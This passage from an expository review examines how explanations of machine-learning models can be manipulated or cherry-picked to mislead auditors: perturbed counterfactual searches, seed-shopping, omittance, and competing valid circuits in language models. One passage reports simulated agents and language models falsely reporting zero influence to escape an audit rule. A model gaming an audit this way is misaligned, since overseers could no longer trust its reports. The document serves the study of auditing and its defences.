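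where τ is the largest gap the auditor will accept. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that could pass this test and still let the provider offer much cheaper recourse to the people outside the protected group.

The manipulation exploits the way many counterfactual searches work. The search of Wachter and colleagues, for example, starts at the person's own record and moves in small steps that lower a combined penalty for changing the record and missing the wanted output. It stops at a local minimum, where no small step lowers the penalty, although there may be a better minimum elsewhere. Two searches that start from similar records can therefore end at different local minima.

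A neural network is flexible enough for its owner to influence where a search for counterfactuals ends up. Slack and colleagues describe a loan model that appears to offer men and women similar recourse. When the provider adds half a year to a man's age before starting the search, it finds a much smaller change that would get him the loan. He doesn't have to lie about his age, because the altered record is only a starting point, and the researchers still measure the change from his real record.

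They call this small alteration a perturbation, and they train it together with the model. The training has five aims:

- The model should predict accurately.
- Searches that start from real records should cost both groups about the same on average, so that the model looks fair to an auditor.
- Searches that start from the perturbed records of people outside the protected group should find much cheaper recourse.
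- The perturbation should be small.
- The model should give the perturbed records the favourable decision, so that a search starting from one of them ends close by.

If the training succeeds, small changes to the favoured people's real records would get them a favourable decision, but a search that starts from those records doesn't find these changes.

This route depends on there being multiple valid explanations and multiple good models. A favoured person has at least two valid counterfactuals, one requiring large changes and one requiring small changes, and the provider decides which one the search will return. The provider also needs a model that leads the search to that counterfactual, and it can look for one because many models predict about equally well. The simpler route, in which the provider just chooses an explanation, doesn't require a special model.

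### How well the training worked

Slack and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks on two datasets. The first, Communities and Crime, describes US communities, and the networks predicted whether each had violent crime. The protected group was majority-Black communities, and the favourable outcome was a low-risk prediction. The second, German Credit, contains financial information about individuals, and the networks predicted whether each was a high credit risk. The protected group was women.

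The researchers trained a separate model against each of four search methods: the method of Wachter and colleagues, a sparse version of it that favours changing fewer features, DiCE, and a method that uses prototypes to steer the search towards realistic cases. On the Communities and Crime dataset, an unmodified network had an accuracy of 81.2 percent.

| Search method | Cost for protected group | Cost for everyone else | Cost for everyone else after perturbation | Cost reduction | Accuracy of manipulated model |
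|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Sparse version | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times | 81.1% |

An auditor who used the method of Wachter and colleagues would have seen almost identical recourse costs for the two groups. The provider could then have used the perturbation to offer the favoured communities recourse at a twentieth of the cost. The manipulation was less well hidden with DiCE, where the protected group's recourse already cost about 7 points more before any perturbation, a gap that a strict auditor would have noticed.

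The twentyfold reduction is also an outlier. Slack and colleagues summarise their results as a 2- to 20-fold reduction in the cost of recourse, but seven of the eight reductions were between 1.8-fold and 4.5-fold. On German Credit they were all close to twofold. The researchers suggest the manipulation worked less well there because the search could change only seven features, compared with 99 on Communities and Crime. The German Credit figures are only a rough guide, since for two of the methods the published costs don't match the published gaps and reductions.

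Slack and colleagues write that the manipulation doesn't reduce accuracy. This is nearly true for the method of Wachter and colleagues and for DiCE, but accuracy on Communities and Crime fell by 3.3 percentage points for the sparse version and by 2 for the prototype method. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), a shorter companion paper, reports that all four models were within 1 percent of the unmodified network's accuracy, which doesn't fit these figures. Still, an auditor who sees only the manipulated model has nothing to compare it with and might not notice a loss of three points.

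Checking whether the advice is realistic wouldn't help much either. Slack and colleagues measured how unusual the counterfactuals were compared with real cases that had the favourable outcome. For two of the search methods on Communities and Crime, the manipulated models' counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic than an ordinary model's, and the ones found after the perturbation, which required smaller changes, were more realistic.

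The main results don't include how much people in the protected group would have to change to get a better outcome after the same perturbation. If the perturbation also reduced the changes they needed, the model itself would not favour either group, and the unfairness would come from the provider's decision to perturb only some people's records.

The provider also has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a model trained against one method would also mislead an auditor who used another. Until someone tests this, auditors have good reason to run several methods, including some that don't move step by step from the person's record. Disagreement between methods gives a provider more explanations to choose from, but it could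 also help an auditor. If one method found a counterfactual that required much smaller changes than another's, the auditor would know that the other method had missed it.

### Defences against a manipulated model

The researchers tried several defences on Communities and Crime. Adding random noise to the person's record before starting the search worked best. It cut the reduction for the method of Wachter and colleagues from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model's accuracy also fell, to 75.3 percent. Starting from a completely random point left a reduction of 4.3 times, and starting from the average of the cases with a favourable prediction left one of 16.9 times.

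Allowing the search to change fewer features also made the manipulation less effective. The researchers removed ten features at a time until 59 were left, with little effect on the model's accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate too, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 percent, a loss that many companies would not accept.

Adding random noise to the search and limiting which features it may change work best as defences when the auditor runs the search. If the provider runs it, both defences give the provider new ways to choose an explanation. Random noise produces different explanations on different runs, so the provider can repeat the search until it gets one it likes. The provider could also leave gender out of the features the search may change.

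### Whether several explanations solve the problem

An honest provider could offer several varied counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, which would help people who want a different decision next time. A loan applicant knows things the lender doesn't, such as whether she could change jobs or has a sick relative to look after, so she can pick the option that suits her.

A provider who has to show several counterfactuals can still hide a factor. Suppose there are 12 valid counterfactuals for Alice's rejection, two of which mention gender, and Bob, the provider, has to show her four. He can choose from 495 possible sets, and 210 of them don't mention gender. Even if he drew four at random, he would leave gender out 42 percent of the time, so Alice could conclude very little from its absence. He would have to show her at least 11 for her to be sure of seeing it. A rule that the four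 must be as different as possible would restrict him, but he could still decide how to measure difference and which features may change.

Giving people several explanations doesn't protect them from a manipulated model. Slack and colleagues used DiCE to generate four counterfactuals for each case and counted only the closest one. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the provider could still hide recourse that required changes 4.5 times smaller.

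Brughmans and colleagues consider showing people every counterfactual. The provider would then have nothing to select, but few people would read the long list, and it could reveal a model that was expensive to develop. Researchers have also proposed algorithms that combine many counterfactuals into one summary. Brughmans and colleagues warn that these algorithms may also disagree, leaving the provider to choose between summaries.

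Letting applicants ask their own questions would give them more of the choice. Barocas and colleagues mention interactive tools that show people how particular changes would affect the outcome, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator. With such a tool for Bob's model, Alice could have changed only her gender to "male" and seen the application approved. The test would miss a model that used another feature as a stand-in for gender, and the provider would have to let her change gender in the tool. Companies may also refuse to offer such tools because someone could reconstruct the model by asking enough questions.

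Barocas and colleagues say that providers should, at a minimum, disclose the method they use to generate explanations. Brughmans and colleagues would also require them to document the reasons for their choices and submit them to a third party. An honest provider could go further by fixing its method and settings before it sees any applications, and then using them for everyone. If Bob had committed in this way to his preference for changing fewer features, he would have had to give Alice the gender explanation. But disclosure constrains providers only if it is complete, and a dishonest provider can leave out the details that would expose its choice.

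Barocas and colleagues also propose a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. This would address the conflict of interest directly, but a court would need to know which explanations the provider had withheld. Bordt and colleagues doubt that regulation can remove the provider's discretion as long as the model is a black box. They recommend testing the model's decisions directly where possible, and using a model that people can read if no discretion is acceptable. A readable model would have shown Alice that gender counted against her, though the lender would still have chosen it from many equally accurate ones.

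## Can an auditor tell that an explanation was cherry-picked?

An auditor can check a fairwashed surrogate for uneven errors, but this check doesn't work on a true counterfactual because it has no errors. To show that Bob misled Alice, an auditor would have to show that he should have given her a different explanation, which requires a standard for choosing between true explanations. Hinns and colleagues propose such a standard and test how well an auditor could catch a provider who departs from it.

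### A definition based on ranking

The definition starts with the admissible explanation space, which contains every explanation that the provider's procedure can produce for a particular person. If F is the set of models the provider considers and M is its set of explanation methods, the space for a person x is

E(x) = { m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M }

where m(f, x) is the explanation that method m gives for model f's decision about x. Each method has to return a single answer, so a method that makes random choices counts as a separate method for every random seed (the number that determines those choices). A provider with one model and one method that it runs with ten seeds has at most ten explanations to choose from.

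A utility function u(x, e) then scores each explanation e, and higher scores are better. A provider that prefers sparse explanations could use minus the number of changed features. The scores produce a ranking, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as preferring whichever explanation the software found first. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

The definition doesn't mention intent, so a provider who gave someone the second-best explanation because of a software bug would also have cherry-picked.

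Hinns and colleagues assume that the provider's specification is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the explanations it would produce. Their definition needs this assumption because a provider could otherwise give the lowest score to any explanation that mentions gender, then omit gender while still following its own ranking. The researchers leave it to each field to decide which specifications are sound, so their definition covers only whether a provider followed its specification, not whether the specification was acceptable.

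### One set of explanations, two rankings

Hinns and colleagues illustrate the definition with the example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model rejects her loan application, but any of five sets of changes would have got her the loan.

| Explanation | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Rank by sparsity | Scaled distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
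| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the provider prefers fewer changes, e1 comes first because it changes only income and gender. The next three explanations tie, and the provider ranks them in numerical order. Suppose the provider doesn't want to mention gender and gives the applicant e3, which says she would have got the loan if she had €1,000 more income, had a permanent job and were a year older. The provider has cherry-picked, because e3 ranks third. (The paper's text names e4 as the explanation that avoids gender, but its table shows e4 changing gender.)

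When an auditor asks about this choice, the provider can claim that it prefers the closest explanation. To measure distance, it divides each change in income or age by the range of that feature across the applicant and the five candidates. Incomes run from €25,000 to €35,000, so €1,000 counts as 0.1. Ages run from 30 to 35, so a year counts as 0.2. A change of gender or employment counts as 1. The distances of the two leading candidates are

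e1: √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044

e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025

and e3 now comes first. Both explanations change one yes-or-no feature, so the small changes in income and age decide the order. That order depends on an arbitrary scale, which treats a year of age as equivalent to €2,000 of income. At €3,000 a year, the distance of e3 would be 1.049 and e1 would come first again.

This is omittance, which means leaving out parts of the true specification so that a cherry-picked explanation appears to follow the rules. Here the provider leaves out its original preference for fewer changes. Distance is a standard way to rank counterfactuals, and an auditor who repeated the calculation would agree that e3 is the closest. But the auditor can't see that the provider chose this ranking after finding out that it would put e3 first.

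### What full access can reveal

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With full procedural access, the auditor has the code, models, explanation methods, utility function and random seeds.
- With partial procedural access, something is missing. For example, the provider may keep its model private or share its code without the seeds.
- With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations that people received.

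Even with full access, the auditor sees the specification that the provider states, which may not be the one it used.

The researchers tested full access on the Adult Income data with a random forest and DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019). They used DiCE's random method, which replaces one feature of a person's record with a value from someone else's. If that doesn't change the decision, it replaces two features, then three, and so on until the decision changes.

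In their scenario, a provider runs this method with ten seeds for each of ten people and claims to report the closest explanation. In fact, it avoids any explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor reruns all ten seeds, finds closer explanations for some of the people and catches the provider. (The formula for the provider's real preference seems to contain a sign error. It gives explanations that change these features a score of +100,000, which would make them the most preferred.)

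The auditor does worse if the provider claims to prefer fewer changes. For the same ten people, every explanation the provider reported was as sparse as the best one available, so the auditor found no discrepancy. Among the first 100 people in the test data, eight had a sparser explanation available. Two explanations rarely have exactly the same distance, but several often tie for the fewest changed features because that number is a small whole number. The provider can then pick a tied explanation that hides what it wants to hide.

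A larger sample would solve this problem. If 8 percent of cases show a discrepancy, the auditor's chance of finding none falls from 43 percent with ten random cases to 5 percent with 36. The auditor could also enforce the tie-breaking rule, whereas the experiment compared only the explanations' scores. Under a rule such as "the lowest seed wins", only one of the tied explanations is correct, and the auditor could check whether the provider reported it.

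Full access therefore seems more useful than Hinns and colleagues suggest when they call detection "extremely limited in practice". In both tests, a big enough sample revealed that the provider hadn't followed its stated ranking. A provider can avoid this mistake by picking the stated ranking afterwards, as in the loan example. That is easy for one applicant but gets harder with each additional applicant, because the same ranking has to put a convenient explanation first for all of them.

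### When the random seeds are missing

An auditor who doesn't know the seeds can't recreate the exact set of candidates. They might instead check whether the reported explanations are worse than usual, since a provider who avoids certain features has fewer explanations to choose from.

Hinns and colleagues tested this idea on 500 people. They varied the model's seed 50 times and the counterfactual search's seed 50 times. For each seed, they ran the search once with all features open to change and once with all but the sensitive ones, for a total of 200 runs. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* presents this restriction as an ordinary way to refine the search.

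In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted run with the same seeds. This can happen because the random method stops at the first explanation that works, and with fewer features to try, it sometimes finds a sparser one. A new seed often changed the average distance and plausibility more than leaving out the sensitive features did, and DiCE's methods differed from each other more than runs of the random method did.

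A poor average score is therefore weak evidence of cherry-picking, and a good one doesn't rule it out. The scores are still somewhat informative, because the restricted run did better in only a quarter of the pairs, and we would expect about half if the restriction had no effect on sparsity. An auditor who could compare many of the provider's runs would probably notice the difference, but a provider usually reports only one.

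An auditor who can query the model can also test for cherry-picking more directly by rerunning the explanation method and counting how often it changes each feature. Suppose unrestricted runs change sex, relationship or marital status for 10 percent of people. The probability that none of 50 reported explanations would change any of these features is then about 0.5 percent. Hinns and colleagues don't report such a count. Their claim that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from others applies to the quality measures they tested, and may not hold for which features the explanations change. A careful provider could still pass this test by hiding a sensitive feature only in the few cases where it would be most embarrassing.

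Rerunning the search can't prove that no better explanation exists, because the next run might find one. But after 300 runs that found nothing better than the reported explanation, an auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in 100 would find a better one. At that rate, an honest provider who ran the search ten times would probably have missed the better explanation too.

### When only the explanations are available

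Customers who distrust a company might pool the explanations they received, perhaps with a journalist's help. Hinns and colleagues offer two propositions about what such a group could learn.

According to one proposition, nobody can detect cherry-picking if the models, methods and utility function are unrestricted. Every conceivable explanation is then admissible, because some method would produce it. To clear the provider, an auditor would have to show that none of them ranks above the reported one, and the researchers argue that no procedure can do this in general.

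The size of the search isn't the main obstacle, though. The researchers note that there are usually finitely many explanations for one person, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the loan example, whole-euro incomes up to €100,000, ages from 18 to 80, two genders and two types of employment give about 25 million combinations, which a computer could check. Checking every combination would become impractical with many more features.

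More fundamentally, the auditor doesn't know the utility function. For any explanation a customer receives, one ranking would put it first and another wouldn't, and the customer sees the same explanation either way. This is enough to prove the proposition, however small the search. It is also why a provider's commitment to a ranking matters so much.

The other proposition applies when the provider has said what type of model it uses. If the explanations together describe a pattern that no model of that type could produce, something in the provider's account must be false. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, which adds up weighted features and approves anyone with a high enough total. The bank tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with an income above €50,000, and a rejected man that he would have got it with an income below €50,000. Her explanation requires income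 to have a positive weight and his requires a negative one, so no linear model could have produced both.

Hinns and colleagues state the condition in terms of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of points for which its models can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. By their proposition, an auditor can detect omittance if the reported explanations would need a family with a higher dimension than the stated family has.

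This condition is narrower than it needs to be. The auditor only has to check whether any model of the stated type fits all the explanations. For example, a bank that claims to approve everyone above some income contradicts itself if it tells a customer to earn less to get approved, even though a model that approves everyone below some income is no more flexible.

However, this test catches false statements about the model, and a provider can cherry-pick without making any. If the bank does use a linear model, all its true explanations will be consistent with a linear model, including those it chose for convenience. A large neural network could fit almost any set of explanations, so a provider's claim to use one would be very hard to disprove. Retail banks have traditionally used simple linear scorecards, but the researchers point out that neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act requires them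 to.

Customers may not have enough data to check whether their explanations are true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied explanations that give a simple rule for how a model treats similar people. A group of customers can test such a rule only if enough of them fall within the region it covers. They proved that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region, so if that share is a tenth as large, the auditor needs about ten times as many cases.

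These regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a linear rule around certain points was either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covered no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They consider some explanations auditable when the data form a table with few features. They also stress that an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead, so a cherry-picked explanation could pass this kind of audit.

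### Why reproducing an explanation isn't enough

If a provider shares its code and seeds, an auditor can rerun the procedure and confirm that it produces the reported explanation. But the auditor can't tell from this how many other procedures the provider tried. For example, a provider could run DiCE with 40 seeds and report only the one result it liked. The auditor could reproduce that result without learning about the other 39 runs.

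The same is true of X-hacking, which Sharma and colleagues describe as "lying through omission." The code for the reported model would run as described, and it doesn't have to include the rejected models.

How much a provider gains from trying many seeds depends on how many people's explanations must use the same seed. Suppose each seed has a 70 percent chance of avoiding gender in any one person's explanation, independently of the others. For one person, the provider will probably succeed on the first or second try. For ten people, about one seed in 35 avoids gender in every explanation, so a provider that tries 100 seeds has a 94 percent chance of finding one. For 100 people, each seed has about a 3 in 10 quadrillion chance, and no realistic search would succeed. A provider that must use one seed for everyone therefore loses most of its freedom to choose among explanations, unless it can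 also vary other settings.

Some seeds are easier to defend than others. InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* gives 17 as the default seed for DiCE's random method, so a provider that reports seed 17 has an innocent reason for using it, although it might have kept the default only because it liked the result.

To limit these choices, Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers declare their seeds in advance or combine the results of several seeds. They also recommend stating the computing budget as a number of search steps, because how much searching fits in a time limit depends on the hardware. Above all, they want regulators in fields such as banking to agree on standard methods and rankings. If a regulator had required ranking by sparsity in the loan example, the lender couldn't have switched to distance to justify e3. The lender could still have tried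 several models before choosing one, unless the standard covered that choice too.

### Testing for what was left out

An auditor who can query the model can search for the missing explanation without having to prove that the provider hid it. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a model that people can only query remotely to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. A single rejected guest can't expose him, because he can always invent an acceptable rule that fits that rejection. But if he blames white shoes and then lets in someone else wearing them, his explanation must be false.

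For a model, the equivalent is a pair of people who have the same legitimate features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such pairs are to find by training 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and swapping sensitive features between real profiles. Swapping four features at once (employment, age, foreigner status, and a combined feature for sex and personal status) changed 4.25 percent of predictions, while swapping only the combined feature changed 0.27 percent.

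From these rates, they calculated that a user would have to test 160 and 2,555 pairs respectively to be 99 percent confident of finding one. But those figures are for 99.9 percent confidence, and 99 percent would take about 107 and 1,700. A regulator could easily run that many queries, but a provider might block a customer who tried. Finding a pair proves that the model uses a sensitive feature, but a search that finds none can't completely rule it out.

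*XAudit* (2022) found that explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases remained difficult. The study left approximate and incorrect explanations to future work. A cherry-picked counterfactual is correct, so an auditor would still learn something about the model from it, but the provider would have chosen what the auditor learned.

An auditor who mainly checks the features an explanation mentions rewards the provider for leaving features out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analysed this problem for language models that report how strongly each part of an input influenced their answer. The auditor changes one part of the input several times, records the share of changes that alter the answer, and penalises the squared difference between that share and the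 reported influence.

Suppose changing one part of the input alters the answer half the time, and the auditor tests that part three times. Three tests give only a rough estimate, so even an honest report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.083. A false report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.333. But if the auditor allocates tests in proportion to reported influence, they won't test a part with a reported influence of 0, and the false report incurs no penalty.

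Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the most rewarding report. Under proportional testing, it falsely reported 36.9 percent of the factors as having no influence. When the auditor set aside 10 percent of the tests and spread them evenly regardless of the report, about 98 percent of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models followed the same incentives when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each option, but did so much less when the models had to work it out themselves. Bob fears exposure rather than a penalty for imprecise estimates, but an auditor who tested only income and years worked would miss the role of gender in his model for the same reason.

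### How far the findings carry

Reproducing an explanation doesn't reveal what the provider withheld, whatever the dataset. The detection rates, however, depend on the dataset, and they come from one dataset, one type of model and mainly one explanation method. DiCE's random method accepts the first explanation that works, so it probably makes cherry-picking look harder to detect than a more thorough search would. According to InterpretML, this method gives less sparse explanations than DiCE's main implementation. A method with no random choices would produce the same explanation every time, so an auditor with access to the model could check it exactly.

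On Adult Income, changing the seed of the counterfactual search affected sparsity more than changing the model's seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found the opposite in data from four online courses. It used counterfactuals to score feature importance for 100 students per course. Retraining the model with new seeds changed the scores a lot, while rerunning the explanation method changed them much less, and hardly at all for two courses. The studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that what an auditor most needs disclosed may vary. For the course data, an auditor would need the trained model far more than the explanation method's seed.

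Providers can also choose between methods. Brughmans and colleagues found disagreement between methods across 40 datasets, which suggests that a provider could have plenty of choice even if none of its methods used random numbers. They didn't test whether an auditor could detect the choice. Mothilal and colleagues evaluated DiCE on four datasets, and researchers could start by repeating the detection experiments on the three that Hinns and colleagues didn't use, which cover bail decisions, credit risk and Lending Club loans.

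## Do circuits inside neural networks also come in many valid versions?

Several different circuits can pass the tests researchers use to check them, so a provider who reports one may be choosing among many, as with surrogates and counterfactuals. This can happen even though the tests intervene on the network's own components, which makes circuits look harder to manipulate than those other explanations.

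How much that choice matters depends on how the circuits differ. Plurality is harmless when different subgraphs carry out the same computation. For example, two circuits for a copying task might use different connections to move the same letter to the end of the prompt, and a reader would learn much the same from either. Plurality is consequential when the circuits support different accounts of what the model does. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications and two circuits pass the tests, one carrying only information about income and the other also carrying information about gender. A provider could mislead people by reporting only the first.

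### Counting every explanation of a small network

A large model has too many subgraphs to check them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and return 1 if either is true. A full explanation has to say which algorithm the network uses and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can look for these in either order, and Méloux and colleagues tried both:

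- Starting from the circuit, they looked for subgraphs that compute XOR on their own, then labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.
- Starting from the algorithm, they looked for neurons that behave like its logic gates. They gave groups of neurons the activations from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two had 159 perfect matches with the network's neurons.

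Many of these explanations probably differ very little. The search counts every subgraph separately, so two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. But the two algorithms involve different steps. Further tests of the outputs can't distinguish them, because XOR has only four possible inputs and both algorithms give the right answer for all of them. Méloux and colleagues note that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a model. Having several is a problem, though, for someone who wants to know what the network computes along the way.

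Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. None of the networks had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how many explanations they have.

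### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for both kinds of plurality in real language models. They used the copying task, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the words were. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band in the models' training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition from each of five openly available Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search algorithm, ACDC, goes through a network's connections, or edges, and removes those that hardly affect the output.

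In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. Circuits from the same band also shared more edges than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap (shared edges as a proportion of all the edges in either circuit) was 38.5 percent within a band and 36.6 percent between bands. This difference is small but statistically reliable. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

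Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits compute different things by using transfer tests, which run a circuit on inputs from a condition other than the one it came from. They started with the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the "rare-word" edges helped with common words almost as much as with rare ones. Across the five models, the benefit for other bands was 81 to 97 percent of that for the edges' own band. The researchers call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

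On its own, the core shared by all five conditions recovered 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 percent in the largest. Adding edges shared by three or four conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, adding edges from a single band instead also closed most of the gap, which suggests that many edges can substitute for each other.

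The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on the extracted circuits. They took the model's activations on one prompt and inserted them while it processed another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94 percent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The circuits didn't always transfer this well. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7 percent accurate on rare words. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even if all the circuits implement the same mechanism, some seem to be less complete versions of it.

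### What counts as running a circuit

A circuit's accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers isolate it. Suppose a circuit includes an attention head and two of its 40 outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps those two edges intact and corrupts the other 38. Source-level evaluation keeps all 40 intact because the head belongs to the circuit, so edges outside the circuit also contribute to its accuracy. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, the more lenient method.

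The researchers measured the difference on the core shared by all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12 percent to about 97 percent. A provider could use this more lenient method to make a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It would inflate the accuracy of a complete circuit much less. The largest model's full circuits were already about 88 percent accurate at the edge level, which leaves little room for improvement.

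### Checking that the tests can find real differences

The transfer tests would be uninformative if they never detected specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt showed whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only the copying and disabling MLP blocks impaired only the memorised answers, so the researchers knew that the rules relied on different components.

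They then extracted circuits from these six models with the same method as before. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, and their accuracy fell from 99.9 to 57.7 percent when the researchers tested them on the other rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

This makes the copying result more credible, but the two rules were unusually easy to separate. The tests might miss mechanisms that partly overlap in a large model. They also treat an edge as the same at every position in the prompt, so they could miss circuits that use the same edges at different positions.

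The researchers repeated the main transfer tests on a grammar task in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and they did reliably better on their own band in only one of the five models, by about two percentage points. Both experiments vary only word frequency, which doesn't change what the model has to do. They show that harmless plurality occurs and that people can easily mistake it for specialisation, but not how often it occurs when inputs differ in more important ways.

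### Circuits that barely overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits with as little in common as possible. They mainly studied GPT-2, a small, older language model, on a standard task called indirect object identification. For instance, the model reads "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" and should continue with "Anna". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

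The researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test case. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5 and 11 percent. They set every edge outside the circuit to zero, so the rest of the model could not contribute to either circuit's results.

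Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many competing mechanisms for the task and no common core. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. However, those 11 edges alone were more than 90 percent accurate, and three of them together were 86.7 percent accurate. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely reduced its accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. Removing all three from the circuits already found cut those circuits' average accuracy to 52 percent, about what guessing between the two names would achieve. When the researchers excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit more than 80 percent accurate.

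Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential, because they could find good circuits without them after splitting the task into two sentence patterns. This is evidence that the model has more than one way to handle each pattern. For the task as a whole, though, the results look more like a tiny shared core surrounded by interchangeable edges than like entirely separate mechanisms. Low overlap is misleading if a few shared edges account for most of the circuits' performance.

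The number of valid circuits also depends on what researchers require of them. Chen and colleagues tested another search method with two requirements. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34 percent. More circuits meet a looser requirement, just as a looser accuracy threshold enlarges a Rashomon set. A provider who can choose the requirement therefore has some control over how many circuits are available.

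### One task, several mechanisms

Circuit researchers usually collect many examples of a task, average each edge's importance over them and keep the most important edges. This always produces a single circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the examples need different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then must say what one of the boxes contains.

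The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A faithfulness of 1 means a circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component corrupted. Each circuit kept 5 percent of the model's edges.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
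| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each single task failed on the other task's examples, but the mixed circuit did well on both. It was largely a merger of the other two, with 28 percent of its edges appearing in both, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

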